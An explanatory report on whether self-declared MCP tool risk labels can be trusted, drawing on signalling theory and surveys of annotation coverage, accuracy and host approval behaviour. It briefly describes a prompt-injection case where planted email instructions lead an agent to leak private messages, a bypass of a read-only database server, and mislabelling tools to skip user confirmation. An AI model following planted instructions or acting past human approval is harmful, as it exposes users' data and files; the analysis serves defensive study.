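# Can Self-Declared Risk Labels on Agent Tools Be Trusted?

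## Risk labels on agent tools, and when a self-declaration can be believed

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, often without a person approving each step. Each tool is a function that does something like read a file, send an email or delete a record. Outside parties write many of these tools and can attach short machine-readable labels to them, for example to mark a tool as one that only reads data or one that may destroy it. The application running the agent can use the label to decide whether to stop and ask the user. Such a label is a self-declaration, which is a statement that a supplier makes about its own product and that no one outside checks before publication.

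Most agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that added these labels in March 2025. The protocol is now widely used. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July 28, 2026 announcement of a new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Self-declared labels are much older than agents. Website owners, app developers, appliance makers and car makers have all described their own products to people who could not easily check the descriptions. Each knew more about the product than the label's reader did and stood to gain from a flattering label. Tool labels have the same problem, except that the reader is now often a program.

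### From request to deletion

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up some old files. Four parties have a hand in what follows: the user, the AI model, the host and the server. The host is the application that runs the agent, forwards its tool calls and decides whether to ask the user first. The server is the program that offers the tools over MCP, and whoever writes the server also writes the tools' descriptions and labels. (MCP's own documents mostly speak of the "client", the component inside the host that talks to a server. "Host" covers both here.)

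The host first requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description, a specification of the inputs the tool expects and, optionally, labels. The host passes the list to the model, which reads the user's request, picks `delete_file` and fills in the file's name. The host can then forward the call at once, or show the user a dialog naming the file to be deleted before forwarding it. Once the call reaches the server, the server runs its code, deletes the file and returns a short message reporting the result.

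Nobody can stop the deletion after the host has made its choice. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that hosts show confirmation prompts. But it does not require either, and it lets hosts decide how to interact with users, so a host that never asks for confirmation still complies with the protocol.

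Prompts also interrupt the user. Somebody who has handed over a tedious job does not want to approve forty file reads, and a tool that triggers a dialog at every call feels slower than a rival that triggers none. Hosts therefore have a reason to prompt only for some tools, and the labels offer an easy way to choose which. According to the maintainers on the Model Context Protocol blog, the most common use of the labels today is to control confirmation prompts. The server's author, who writes the label, is then the declarer, and the host, which acts on it, is the relying party. If the server runs on someone else's machine, the host can see the tool list and the replies but not the code.

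### The four annotations and their defaults

MCP calls the labels annotations. There are four that describe behavior, each of them optional and each either true or false.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Meaning when false | Value assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool leaves its environment unchanged | The tool may change things | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Changes may be destructive | The tool only adds things | true |
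| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Repeating the call may do more | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | true |

Under the definitions in the Model Context Protocol software kit for Python, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false. That makes sense, since a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything.

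The last column gives the worst case for each annotation. A tool without annotations counts as one that may change or destroy things, do further damage on a second call, and reach the outside world. The rule applies to each annotation separately, so an author who writes only `readOnlyHint: false` has, by default, declared a destructive tool.

Some ordinary tools don't fit these definitions well. Sending an email adds a message and overwrites nothing, so an author could fairly set `destructiveHint` to false, even though the email can't be taken back. A tool that fetches a user's messages and marks them as read has changed its environment, if only slightly. An even harder case is `execute_sql`, a tool the specification uses as an example for a different feature. It runs whatever database query it receives, so one call might look up a customer and another might erase the customer table. The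 annotation stays the same for every call, so the only safe label is the one that fits the worst query, but an author who thinks mainly of lookups may well choose a label that fits only lookups.

An accurate label can also leave out the information the host most needs. As the maintainers note, the risk of a tool that searches emails depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. If the agent can also post to the web, an attacker who plants instructions in one email might get the model to read private messages and send them out, even if both tools are labeled accurately.

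Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The word "hint" in each annotation's name signals this, and under the schema that defines the annotations, hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. When the maintainers first discussed the idea, one of the protocol's inventors asked what a host could do with a flag it cannot trust, and they compromised by letting each host decide how much weight to give a hint. An author can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files, and nothing in the protocol will stop the tool from running, so a host needs some other basis for trusting the label, such as knowing who runs the server.

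The July 28, 2026 version changed none of this. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes, none of which mentions the tool annotations. The warning about trust has the same wording as in the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025). The annotations may still change. The charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations cites six independent proposals to alter them, and the group is considering annotations that a server would set at run time.

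Two of the July changes affect the labels indirectly. The first requires tool lists to carry a suggested storage time, which is five minutes in the specification's example, so that hosts can keep a copy and request the list less often. Labels could already become wrong through drift, a change in what a product does after someone wrote or checked its label, and storing the list adds a short delay before the host sees even an honest correction. The second change concerns elicitation, MCP's way for a server to ask the user a question through the host. A server can now answer a call by asking for more input, and the host retries the call with the user's reply attached. Supabase, a database company, told the maintainers that it wants to use this to have users confirm queries that would delete data. This is a real safeguard, but only if the server's author chooses to ask.

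### Understatement, overstatement and omission

An annotation can mislead a host in three ways, and they differ a good deal in what they cost.

A label understates risk when it presents a tool as less risky than it is. If `delete_file` carries `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false`, a host that relies on the label skips the confirmation dialog, and the user loses the files without a chance to object. A label overstates risk when it presents a tool as more risky than it is. If a search tool carries `destructiveHint: true`, the user has to click through needless warnings. Each click takes little effort, but enough of them may teach people to approve without reading, even when a tool really does delete files.

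Omission is the absence of a label where one would have been informative, and its effect depends on the host. If the host applies the defaults, it treats an unlabeled search tool as destructive, so the omission works like an overstatement. If the host ignores the defaults and treats unlabeled tools as harmless, omitting the label from a tool that deletes things works like an understatement. The maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they honor the defaults, so both cases occur. A single "accuracy" figure for tool labels combines overstatements with understatements, so the errors in a set of labels that is 90% accurate could waste some of the user's time or cause the user to lose files.

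Each kind of error can be honest or deliberate, and the two often look identical from outside. An author can make an honest error by copying a template from another tool, reading "destructive" more narrowly than the host does, or forgetting to update the label after adding a delete option to a read-only tool. An author may also deliberately understate the risk so that the host skips the confirmation prompt. This need not be malicious, since the author may be fairly sure that the tool is harmless and tired of complaints about dialogs.

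The direction of labeling errors gives some evidence about motive. People who lie about their own product usually lie in its favor, whereas confusion should produce errors in both directions. This evidence is weak because the direction also depends on the mix of tools. If most tools in a sample are destructive, most errors will understate the risk even when the labels are random. Dishonesty and confusion also respond to different remedies. Clearer definitions and better software help confused tool authors but don't change what dishonest ones do. Penalties work on dishonest authors, and on careless ones to the extent that they make checking worth the trouble.

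### Cheap talk

When should anyone believe a statement from a party who benefits from being believed? Economists gave the question a precise form in the early 1980s. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who doesn't. The sender sends a message, the receiver then acts, and the action determines how well both of them do. Messages are free and the receiver cannot verify them, which is why economists call this "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender never reports exactly what it knows, so long as the two sides' interests differ. It divides the range of possibilities into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

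To apply this result to tool labels, suppose a tool's true risk, r, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The host chooses a level of caution, and the level that suits it best is r. The tool's author prefers a slightly lower level, r − b, where b measures how far their interests diverge. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one it prefers.

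Say there are two labels, "low" and "high", with a cutoff at x. A host that understands the author's motives will answer "low" with caution x/2, the average risk below the cutoff, and "high" with (1 + x)/2, the average above it. An author whose tool sits exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two labels, which puts that author's favorite level midway between the two answers:

x − b = x/2 + 1/4, and so x = 1/2 + 2b.

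If interests coincide (b = 0), the cutoff between "low" and "high" falls in the middle of the range. If b = 0.1, the cutoff rises to 0.7, and authors call the bottom 70% of the range "low". The host expects this and responds to "low" with caution of 0.35, instead of the 0.25 it would use at b = 0. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff is 1, so authors never use "high" and the label conveys nothing. Adding new annotations to make labels more informative does not help much, because three distinguishable levels are possible only when b is below 1/12. At b = 0.1, a richer vocabulary would give the host no more information than two labels do.

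More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that talk carries more information the closer the two sides' preferences are. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, shows that there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if the two sides have common interests, and that the receiver does no better than if the messages were meaningless if their interests are exactly opposed. A company that writes both the host and the server is close to the common-interest case. A thief who publishes a server to steal files is at the other extreme, where the theory supports the specification's advice to disregard the label. But when a host connects to an unfamiliar server, it is unclear which case applies.

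The theory makes existing practice look better than it is in one respect. It assumes a receiver who knows the sender's motives and discounts every message accordingly. A host that always skips the dialog when `readOnlyHint` is true discounts nothing, so a tool author who wants fewer prompts can get them by setting the hint to true.

### Reading silence as the worst case

In cheap talk, the sender can say anything. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, analyzed the opposite case, in which the sender may keep quiet but cannot lie because the receiver can verify any disclosure. Their result, which economists call unraveling, is much more hopeful.

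Suppose products come in five equally common quality grades, 1 to 5, and each seller can either prove the grade or say nothing. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average grade, 3, so sellers with grades 4 and 5 gain by proving theirs. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 2, so sellers with grade 3 disclose too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and sellers with grade 2 disclose. Only sellers with grade 1 have nothing to gain from disclosing, so all the others disclose without being required to, and buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has grade 1.

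MCP's defaults provide the second half of this mechanism. They treat a missing annotation as the worst value, which gives the developer of a harmless tool a reason to add a label. But MCP lacks the first half. Unraveling works because a seller of grade 1 goods cannot claim a 5, whereas the developer of `delete_file` can set `readOnlyHint: true`. A strict default thus raises the reward for adding a label, whether or not the label is true. Without verification, some developers who would otherwise have omitted a label will understate the risk instead.

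The argument also assumes that senders know they have something to disclose. Many developers of harmless tools may never have heard of annotations, so we can't infer anything about their tools from missing ones. A host that applies the defaults will still interrupt users of these tools with prompts. Such caution is probably right when files are at stake, but the prompts annoy users and give host makers a reason to relax the defaults.

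Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people read silence as bad news. Their game has nearly the same structure as the example above. A sender learns a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can show it to a receiver or withhold it, but cannot lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, and the sender earns more the higher it is. Full unraveling would mean that senders reveal every number above 1 and that receivers who see nothing guess 1.

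The senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate. They expected receivers to guess too high when a sender stayed silent, and many receivers did. For example, if a receiver guesses 2 after silence, a sender with a 1 benefits from staying silent, and a sender with a 2 has no reason to reveal it.

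The laboratory's receivers were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback. People who learn after every round what the sender withheld might do better. A host's users get little feedback of that kind, since they find out that an unlabeled tool was dangerous mainly when it does damage. Unlike the laboratory's receivers, a program can apply the worst-case default consistently. Whether it does depends on the host's developers, who also get complaints from users about prompts.

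### When a false label does not pay

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats these two theories as the ends of a continuum. In cheap talk, lying carries no penalty, and with verifiable disclosure, lying is impossible. Most real declarations fall between the two, where an author can lie but may be penalized for it. Tool annotations are currently close to the cheap-talk end. Audits and penalties could move them away from it, and a short calculation gives an idea of how much of each that would take. From here on, an audit means a check of a declaration against evidence that the declarer does not control.

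Let g be what an author gains from an understated label that nobody detects, for instance extra users who like the absence of prompts. Let F be the cost to the author of getting caught, such as removal from a directory of servers or the loss of customers, and let p be the probability of detection. A truthful label brings a gain of zero. A false one brings g with probability 1 − p and costs F with probability p, so on average it is worth

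(1 − p)g − pF.

This average gain is zero or less exactly when p ≥ g/(g + F). If g = 1 and F = 4, the threshold is 1/5, so an author gains nothing on average by understating risk once the chance of detection reaches 20%. At 10%, the average gain is 0.5. If the penalty is 99 times the gain, a 1% chance of detection is enough. If the penalty only equals the gain, auditors have to catch half of all false labels. If F = 0, where the worst outcome for the author is a corrected label, p has to be 1. Every label then needs a check, and lying still leaves the author no worse off, so the host might as well rely on the check and ignore the label.

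The probability p is the share of tools audited multiplied by the chance that an audit recognizes a false label. If audits catch only half of false labels, reaching the 20% threshold requires auditing 40% of tools. If F = 0 and audits are imperfect, even auditing every tool is not enough.

The formula assumes that a caught author loses the gain. That seems fair for an author who wants more users over the coming year, but it doesn't fit a tool that copies a user's private files on its first call, because the author keeps the files whatever happens to the label afterwards. The average gain is then g − pF, and the threshold rises to g/F, or 25% in the example. If F is smaller than g, the penalty doesn't deter the author even when detection is certain. An author who publishes under a throwaway name has almost nothing to lose, so F is close to zero for the people most likely to steal. Penalties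 can discipline established companies that want fewer prompts, but a host needs a barrier that works before the call to stop anonymous thieves, such as a sandbox, which limits what a tool can reach whatever its label.

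## Tool annotations as published: how many exist and how accurate they are

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found at least one of the four annotations on 74.0% of the 98,291 tools they collected, and all four on 61.7%. They copied the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on July 27, 2026, and requested a tool list from each of its 9,234 remote servers, which run on their owners' machines. The tools came from the 4,838 servers that returned at least one.

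Much of this comes from a single publisher, listed as pipeworx-io. It runs 1,274 of the servers that replied, and its 44,227 tools make up 45% of the total. All of these tools have all four annotations. Without this publisher, 52.8% of tools have at least one annotation and 30.3% have all four. The most common choice is then no annotation, at 47.2%.

Servers that users install on their own machines do somewhat worse. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined a random sample of 400 from the 7,258 active servers available through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying any passwords. Only 195 started, and 194 of those offered tools. Of these, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. In total, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no annotations.

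None of the 194 servers had annotations on only some of its tools, though an earlier run of the same study found four such servers among 214. Server authors seem to decide once per server whether to annotate tools, so a missing annotation reflects that decision more than anything about the tool itself.

Choosing well-known servers can distort the picture in either direction. By Afsar's method, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations on a hand-picked list of 24 reference and popular servers. But in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 servers with high GitHub star rankings and found that 82.5% of tools lacked them (all but 325 of 1,856). Part of the difference may be due to the age of the data, since Shi, Fu and colleagues were collecting theirs by February 2026.

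| Sample | Tools | Share with at least one annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Random locally installed servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Popular GitHub servers (Shi, Fu and colleagues) | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Coverage will probably rise, because companies that run tool directories have begun to require annotations. Anthropic, which created MCP, requires every tool in its directory to have `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint`. Missing annotations account for 30% of rejections, more than any other reason, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*. OpenAI's submission rules list incorrect or missing annotations as a common cause of rejection. Such rules may improve coverage more than accuracy, because a reviewer can see at a glance that an annotation is missing but has to examine the tool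 to find out that one is wrong.

### How few tools carry a destructive label

In the registry census, 65.8% of tools had a value for `destructiveHint`, the annotation that bears most directly on damage. Most of these values are of no use to the host, because the same tools are also marked `readOnlyHint: true`, and `destructiveHint` is meaningful only for tools that make changes.

Of every 1,000 tools in the census, about 658 have a value for `destructiveHint`, but 528 of those are also marked read-only, which makes the value meaningless. (The match with the 52.8% above is a coincidence.) That leaves 129 tools, after rounding, on which the annotation is meaningful. Of these, 31 have `destructiveHint: true` and 98 have `destructiveHint: false`. The figures are similar without the large publisher, with the annotation meaningful on 11.7% of tools and 3.2% labeled destructive.

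Besides the 31, about 260 tools in 1,000 have no annotations, and MCP's defaults assign them the worst case. A host that follows the defaults would therefore treat at least 291 tools in 1,000 as destructive, nine in ten of them because the author supplied no annotations.

Trofimov and Novikov could not tell whether 3.1% is too low, because they saw only what servers declared and called none of the tools. Answering that question requires evidence about what the tools do.

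### What the source code shows

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for that evidence in source code. It counted a tool as destructive if a call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This is broader than MCP's definition, which excludes tools that only add things.

The sample consisted of 1,000 public GitHub repositories, the 200 with the most stars and 800 others chosen at random, from the 17,554 in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript that the registry lists. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 that looked destructive, for instance because the name contained "delete" or "send", or because the tool's author had set `destructiveHint: true`.

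The researchers selected 366 of the flagged tools for closer reading. Two AI models from different companies independently read each tool's code, and a third model settled disagreements. The review classified 269 of the 366 as destructive. The first two models agreed on whether a tool was destructive 89% of the time, and on what protection it had 95% of the time.

The sample deliberately contains too many popular repositories and too many tools with unusual protections. To correct for this, Yao and colleagues weighted each tool by the number of tools it stands for, which is

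w × N/n,

where N is the number of flagged tools in its group, n is the number the models read, and w is the number of repositories that each sampled repository represents. For example, the program provisionally found neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on 404 flagged tools in the randomly drawn repositories. The models read 71 of those, and each repository represents 17,354/800, or about 21.7. Each of the 71 tools therefore stands for about 123 tools. A tool of the same type from the 200 most-starred repositories stands for only seven.

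The rule-based program also missed a great deal. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found 319 destructive tools among 1,519, and the program had flagged just 54 of them. They added the other 265 to the estimate, with these results:

| Protection that the server provides | Estimated share of destructive tools | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive label and no confirmation | 70% | 43–88% |
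| A destructive label only | 20% | 6.1–44% |
| A confirmation that the AI model can supply itself | 8.9% | 4.4–16% |
| A question to the user, skipped if the host cannot relay it | 0.2% | not given |
| Refusal unless a person has answered | 0.5% | not given |

The first two rows add up to about 90%, a fairly reliable total with an interval of 82% to 95%. The split between them is much less certain, because the missed tools came from only 17 repositories and one large repository can shift it. The most-starred repositories did not clearly do better than the rest. In them, 43% of the flagged destructive tools had neither a label nor confirmation, compared with 34% elsewhere.

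The first row counts both tools that have no annotations and tools whose annotations present them as safe, so the 70% is not a rate of false labels. A host that honors the defaults would still prompt for the unannotated tools, so only the tools annotated as safe would mislead it.

Servers seldom make up for missing labels by asking the user for confirmation. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mentioned elicitation, the protocol's mechanism for this. Those repositories contained 168 tools that asked before a destructive action by default. If the host could not relay the question, 38 of these tools refused to go ahead, 100 accepted a confirmation that the model could give on its own, and 30 ran without one. Some developers deliberately leave confirmation to the host. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off its confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive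 tool calls themselves". That developer was open about the choice, but it works only if the host does gate those calls.

### Destructive tools with safe labels

For a host that follows the defaults, the dangerous case is a destructive tool with a safe label, meaning `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false`. One calculation by Yao and colleagues comes close to measuring how common this is. They paired every destructive tool in the sample with each of 41 hosts. If all the hosts prompted for every tool without a safe label, destructive calls would still go through without approval in 5.4% of the pairs. In each of these pairs, the destructive tool has a safe label and no server-side confirmation.

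Every host in this calculation follows the same rule, so the 5.4% depends almost entirely on the tools. It can serve as a rough estimate of how often labels understate risk, with about one destructive tool in 18 carrying a safe label. Adding the tools that the program had failed to flag raises the figure to at least 10.6%, or about one in nine. The true figure could be higher because the program never found some of the tools in the code, and the researchers assumed that those had no annotations.

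The increase from 5.4% to 10.6% is expected. A destructive label was one of the reasons for flagging a tool, so the flagged group overrepresents correctly labeled tools. Such a program misses tools that overwrite files but have a harmless name and a safe label.

Some of these safe labels are debatable rather than false. For example, the study counts an email tool as destructive, but such a tool can fairly carry `destructiveHint: false`. The AI models also somewhat overused the destructive label. Two people checked 60 of the tools, and on the 56 whose effects they felt sure about, they disagreed with the models five times. Each time, the models had labeled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Yao and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools.

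That correction could matter more than it seems to, because the disputed tools may be concentrated among those with safe labels. An author who considers renaming harmless will probably label the tool as safe. Since the 12% is larger than the 5.4%, it is possible, though unlikely, that every safe label in the flagged group is defensible. The share also rests on few cases, because the models judged only 269 tools destructive, and it is reported without a confidence interval.

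Other limits lower the estimate. It leaves out destructive tools that have a safe label but get confirmation from the server. Also, a GitHub repository shows what the author published, while a remote server may run different code. On balance, 5% to 10% is a reasonable working figure for how often destructive tools carry safe labels, but it is not a measurement.

Under the uniform rule, users would still have to approve about 82% of calls to flagged tools that turned out to be harmless, which implies, by the same calculation, that only about 17.5% of those tools have safe labels. Among tools that look risky, a safe label is roughly three times as common on harmless tools (17.5%) as on destructive ones (5.4%). If a risky-looking tool has an even chance of being destructive, a safe label lowers that chance to 5.4/(5.4 + 17.5), or about 24%. The label is informative, but few people would let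 a tool change their files without approval at that level of risk.

Across tools in general, a safe label is more likely to be correct, because most tools are harmless. In the 40 repositories that the researchers listed in full, 21% of tools were destructive. If 10.6% of those carry safe labels, then about 2.2% of all tools are destructive but labeled safe. In the registry census, without the largest publisher, at least 34.5% of tools carried safe labels. Dividing 2.2% by 34.5% suggests that roughly 6% of safe labels are on destructive tools. The two studies cover different servers, and the 21% is a raw count, so this estimate is meaningful only as an order of magnitude. Still, it shows how most safe labels can be correct even though a safe label on a tool called `purge_records` deserves little trust.

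### Written descriptions are a different test

Researchers have checked the plain-language descriptions of tools more directly than the annotations. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They could compare the description with the underlying code for 17,030 of these tools. They had an AI model make each comparison twice, asking it once to confirm that the two matched and once to look for a mismatch. If the answers differed, they had the model compare both sets of reasons and give a final answer.

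It found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 11.2% of those compared. They came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total. About three quarters of them did something other than what their descriptions suggested. Most often, the description included a feature that the code lacked.

The remaining 24.8%, about 470 tools, had undeclared side effects. Their descriptions didn't mention that they changed stored data or settings, used a lot of computing resources, or sent information elsewhere. One tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file to text, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Another saved code to a file, as described, but also changed the file's permissions. Tools with more than one fault were counted only under the main one, so probably more than 470 had undeclared side effects. For example, the description of a tool for a trading exchange stated that the user would have to approve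 each order, but the code submitted orders without asking for approval.

None of this measures the accuracy of the four annotations, so it would be wrong to say that 11.2% of tool labels are false. The trading tool could have had a correct `destructiveHint: true` next to its false description, and a tool described as deleting records could still have `readOnlyHint: true`. Many of the description errors also have no matching annotation, since no hint covers whether a promised feature exists.

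The study found that server authors describe about one in nine of their own tools incorrectly. The earlier *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 10,240 servers and similarly found that the two matched only partially or rarely for around 13% of the servers. There is little reason to expect server authors to be much more careful with annotations, which few users ever see.

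### A read-only claim that proved false

A tool's author can also sincerely label it safe and be wrong. In November 2024 Anthropic released a reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The server let an agent read data, and its code was supposed to block every attempt to change that data. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reported a way around the block that allowed the researchers to run any command, including one that deleted all the tables.

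Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The code contained a real but flawed safeguard. The correction was slow, however. A security researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release, and Datadog independently reported it, with a patch, on April 1, 2025. Anthropic fixed its public source code on May 29 and archived the server the same day, but it did not update the package that people install, which still had 21,000 downloads a week in August.

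The server came out four months before MCP had annotations, and Datadog examined its general promise of read-only access, not a `readOnlyHint`. But a developer who believed the safeguard worked would have set the hint to true in good faith. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59333* (2025) describes another database server whose read-only mode failed, and Rapid7, a security company, lists a similar fault in a PostgreSQL server from Amazon's cloud division.

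In cases like these, checking labels by reading code can miss the error, because a reader who sees a safeguard may conclude, as the author did, that the tool is read-only. Running the tool and trying to make it write is more likely to reveal the mistake.

### Nobody has tested the annotations by running the tools

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a sample of tools and compared their effects with their four annotations. Yao and colleagues read code, Trofimov and Novikov read tool lists, and Afsar started servers but called nothing that could have side effects.

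*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) comes closest to measuring the accuracy of tool annotations, but it compares declared and observed behavior only for contact with outside networks. The study took 100 popular MCP repositories and got 35 servers to run automatically. A second round called more of the tools on 33 of these servers and monitored attempts to reach the network. To determine what each server declared, the study sorted its tools into categories using names, descriptions and similar information, but not the `openWorldHint` annotation.

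The tools on five servers declared network access and used it. Ten servers had no such declaration and showed no sign of traffic. Four servers tried to reach the network although their tools' descriptions didn't suggest they would, and one of these attempts came from a tool for desktop settings. The descriptions on these four may understate network access, but the sorting method may also have missed a declaration.

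The other 14 servers declared network access but never used it during the test. Their declarations may still be accurate, since the right input or password might have triggered a connection. Running tools is therefore an incomplete check on their labels. A deletion would disprove a read-only label, but harmless calls can't prove the label correct, however many are made. The calls in this study were also deliberately non-destructive, so they were unlikely to reveal a false `readOnlyHint` on a tool that deletes things.

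### What the labels say about their authors' motives

In the sample of 1,000 tools above, 626 carried a safe label and 31 a destructive one. This gap could mean that tool authors are playing down the risks to avoid prompts. They have a reason to, because in Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always trigger a prompt.

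But MCP's defaults would produce the same imbalance even if every author were honest. A host that follows them prompts the user for every unlabeled tool. Setting `readOnlyHint: true` on a search tool removes those prompts, while setting `destructiveHint: true` on a deletion tool changes nothing, so authors have a practical reason to add only the safe label. In March 2026, the maintainers also recommended on the Model Context Protocol blog that server authors mark tools as read-only if they only read, non-destructive if they only add, and closed-domain if they do not deal with the outside world. All three settings lower a tool's apparent risk, so an author who followed this advice exactly would never publish a warning.

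Because safe labels far outnumber destructive ones, accidental errors would also tend to make tools look safer than they are. If authors got 5% of each kind of label wrong, about 31 of the 626 safe labels would be false, but only one or two of the 31 destructive labels would be. Errors would favor the authors by about twenty to one even if no author lied.

Developers can also mislabel tools by accident in many ways. Some never choose their labels. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* shows that ToolUniverse, a framework for building tools, labels tools read-only and non-destructive by default. If a developer adds a tool that deletes data and forgets to override the default, the tool is falsely labeled safe. PraisonAI, another framework, can guess annotations from words in a tool's name, so a tool with an unusual name may get the wrong label.

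Errors in descriptions also seem to come from habit. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of the errors were of that server's most frequent type. Copying one template from tool to tool would produce this pattern. The most common error, describing a feature that doesn't exist, makes a tool look more useful rather than safer.

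An estimated 20% of destructive tools carry a destructive label and no other protection, even though the label gains tool authors little. Some may add it to comply with directory rules, but the labeling fits poorly with the idea that tool authors in general are trying to avoid the prompts.

These numbers could still include deliberate understatement of risk. Trofimov and Novikov decline to infer intent from their data, and Yao and colleagues assume that servers are honest. The surveys are also poorly suited to finding thieves, who may be few and have good reason to make their code look normal.

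Comparing error rates between annotations could help show whether authors mislabel tools deliberately. Authors can benefit from a false `readOnlyHint` because it can let a tool run without prompts. They have little reason to lie about `idempotentHint`, which mostly affects whether a host may retry a failed call. If the errors are accidental, the two annotations should have similar error rates after adjusting for the mix of tools. A clear excess of false `readOnlyHint` labels would suggest that some authors mislabel tools to avoid prompts. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

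## What agent applications do with tool annotations

A tool's label, true or false, has no effect unless the host acts on it. Most open-source hosts don't act on labels because they run every tool call without asking the user, so there is no approval prompt for a label to turn off.

The evidence for this comes from the other half of the study by Yao and colleagues, which examined 41 open-source hosts: 25 applications, such as coding agents, chat programs and workflow platforms, and 16 software kits for building agents. The selection favors the projects with the most GitHub stars in each category. For each host, an AI coding agent traced an ordinary tool call through the source code and noted whether any step paused to prompt the user. It assumed a fresh installation with default settings or, for a kit, the simplest use in the documentation. A second agent, from a different company, repeated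 the work for 20 of the hosts and got the same result for each.

| What the host does by default with an ordinary tool call | Applications | Software kits |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user first | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the annotations (Codex CLI) | 1 | 0 |
| Lets an AI classifier decide (Qwen Code) | 1 | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 16 | 16 |

The 16 applications in the last row include the coding assistant Cline, the chat programs LibreChat and Open WebUI, and the workflow platform n8n. Three of the 16 check a few special cases. LobeHub, for instance, prompts the user about blacklisted shell commands and files that hold credentials, but runs an ordinary deletion without a prompt.

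A destructive label made no difference to whether the host prompts the user in 39 of the 41 hosts. The exceptions are Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, and Qwen Code, where an AI model judges each call. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, normally prompts but skips the prompt for tools marked read-only and for servers running in a sandbox. Only Codex CLI and VS Code have a fixed rule that depends on annotations.

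The makers of software kits leave approval out by design because developers who build on a kit can add it. Seven of the 16 kits have an approval option that is off by default. Five others let the developer insert code that runs before each call, and four offer neither.

### How many applications have an approval step at all

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined a much larger group of 1,723 open-source GitHub applications, each with at least ten stars. An AI model read selected files from each application and classified its controls. When the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of the model's classifications were correct. Of the 1,714 applications they could classify, 638 (37.2%) had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it.

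This is close to the 8 of 25 applications (32%) in which Yao and colleagues found a rule-based prompt. However, Majeed and colleagues checked whether the code contains an approval step, while Yao and colleagues checked whether it operates in a fresh installation. Both studies cover 5ire, a chat application. Majeed and colleagues give it as an example of an application that asks for confirmation, while Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The two teams may have examined different versions, but an approval option that the user has to switch on would also explain the difference.

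Allow lists are far more common than approval prompts. In 77.2% of the applications, the user can switch servers or tools on and off, and tools that are on run without further approval. This is consistent with the maintainers' remark on the Model Context Protocol blog that most hosts treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions. Another 20.0% have neither an allow list nor an approval step, although most of these keep a log.

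Annotations could be useful for allow lists, for example to enable only the read-only tools of a new server. In March 2026, however, the maintainers knew of no host that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. They attributed the uneven use of annotations to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has.

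### What happens when nobody asks

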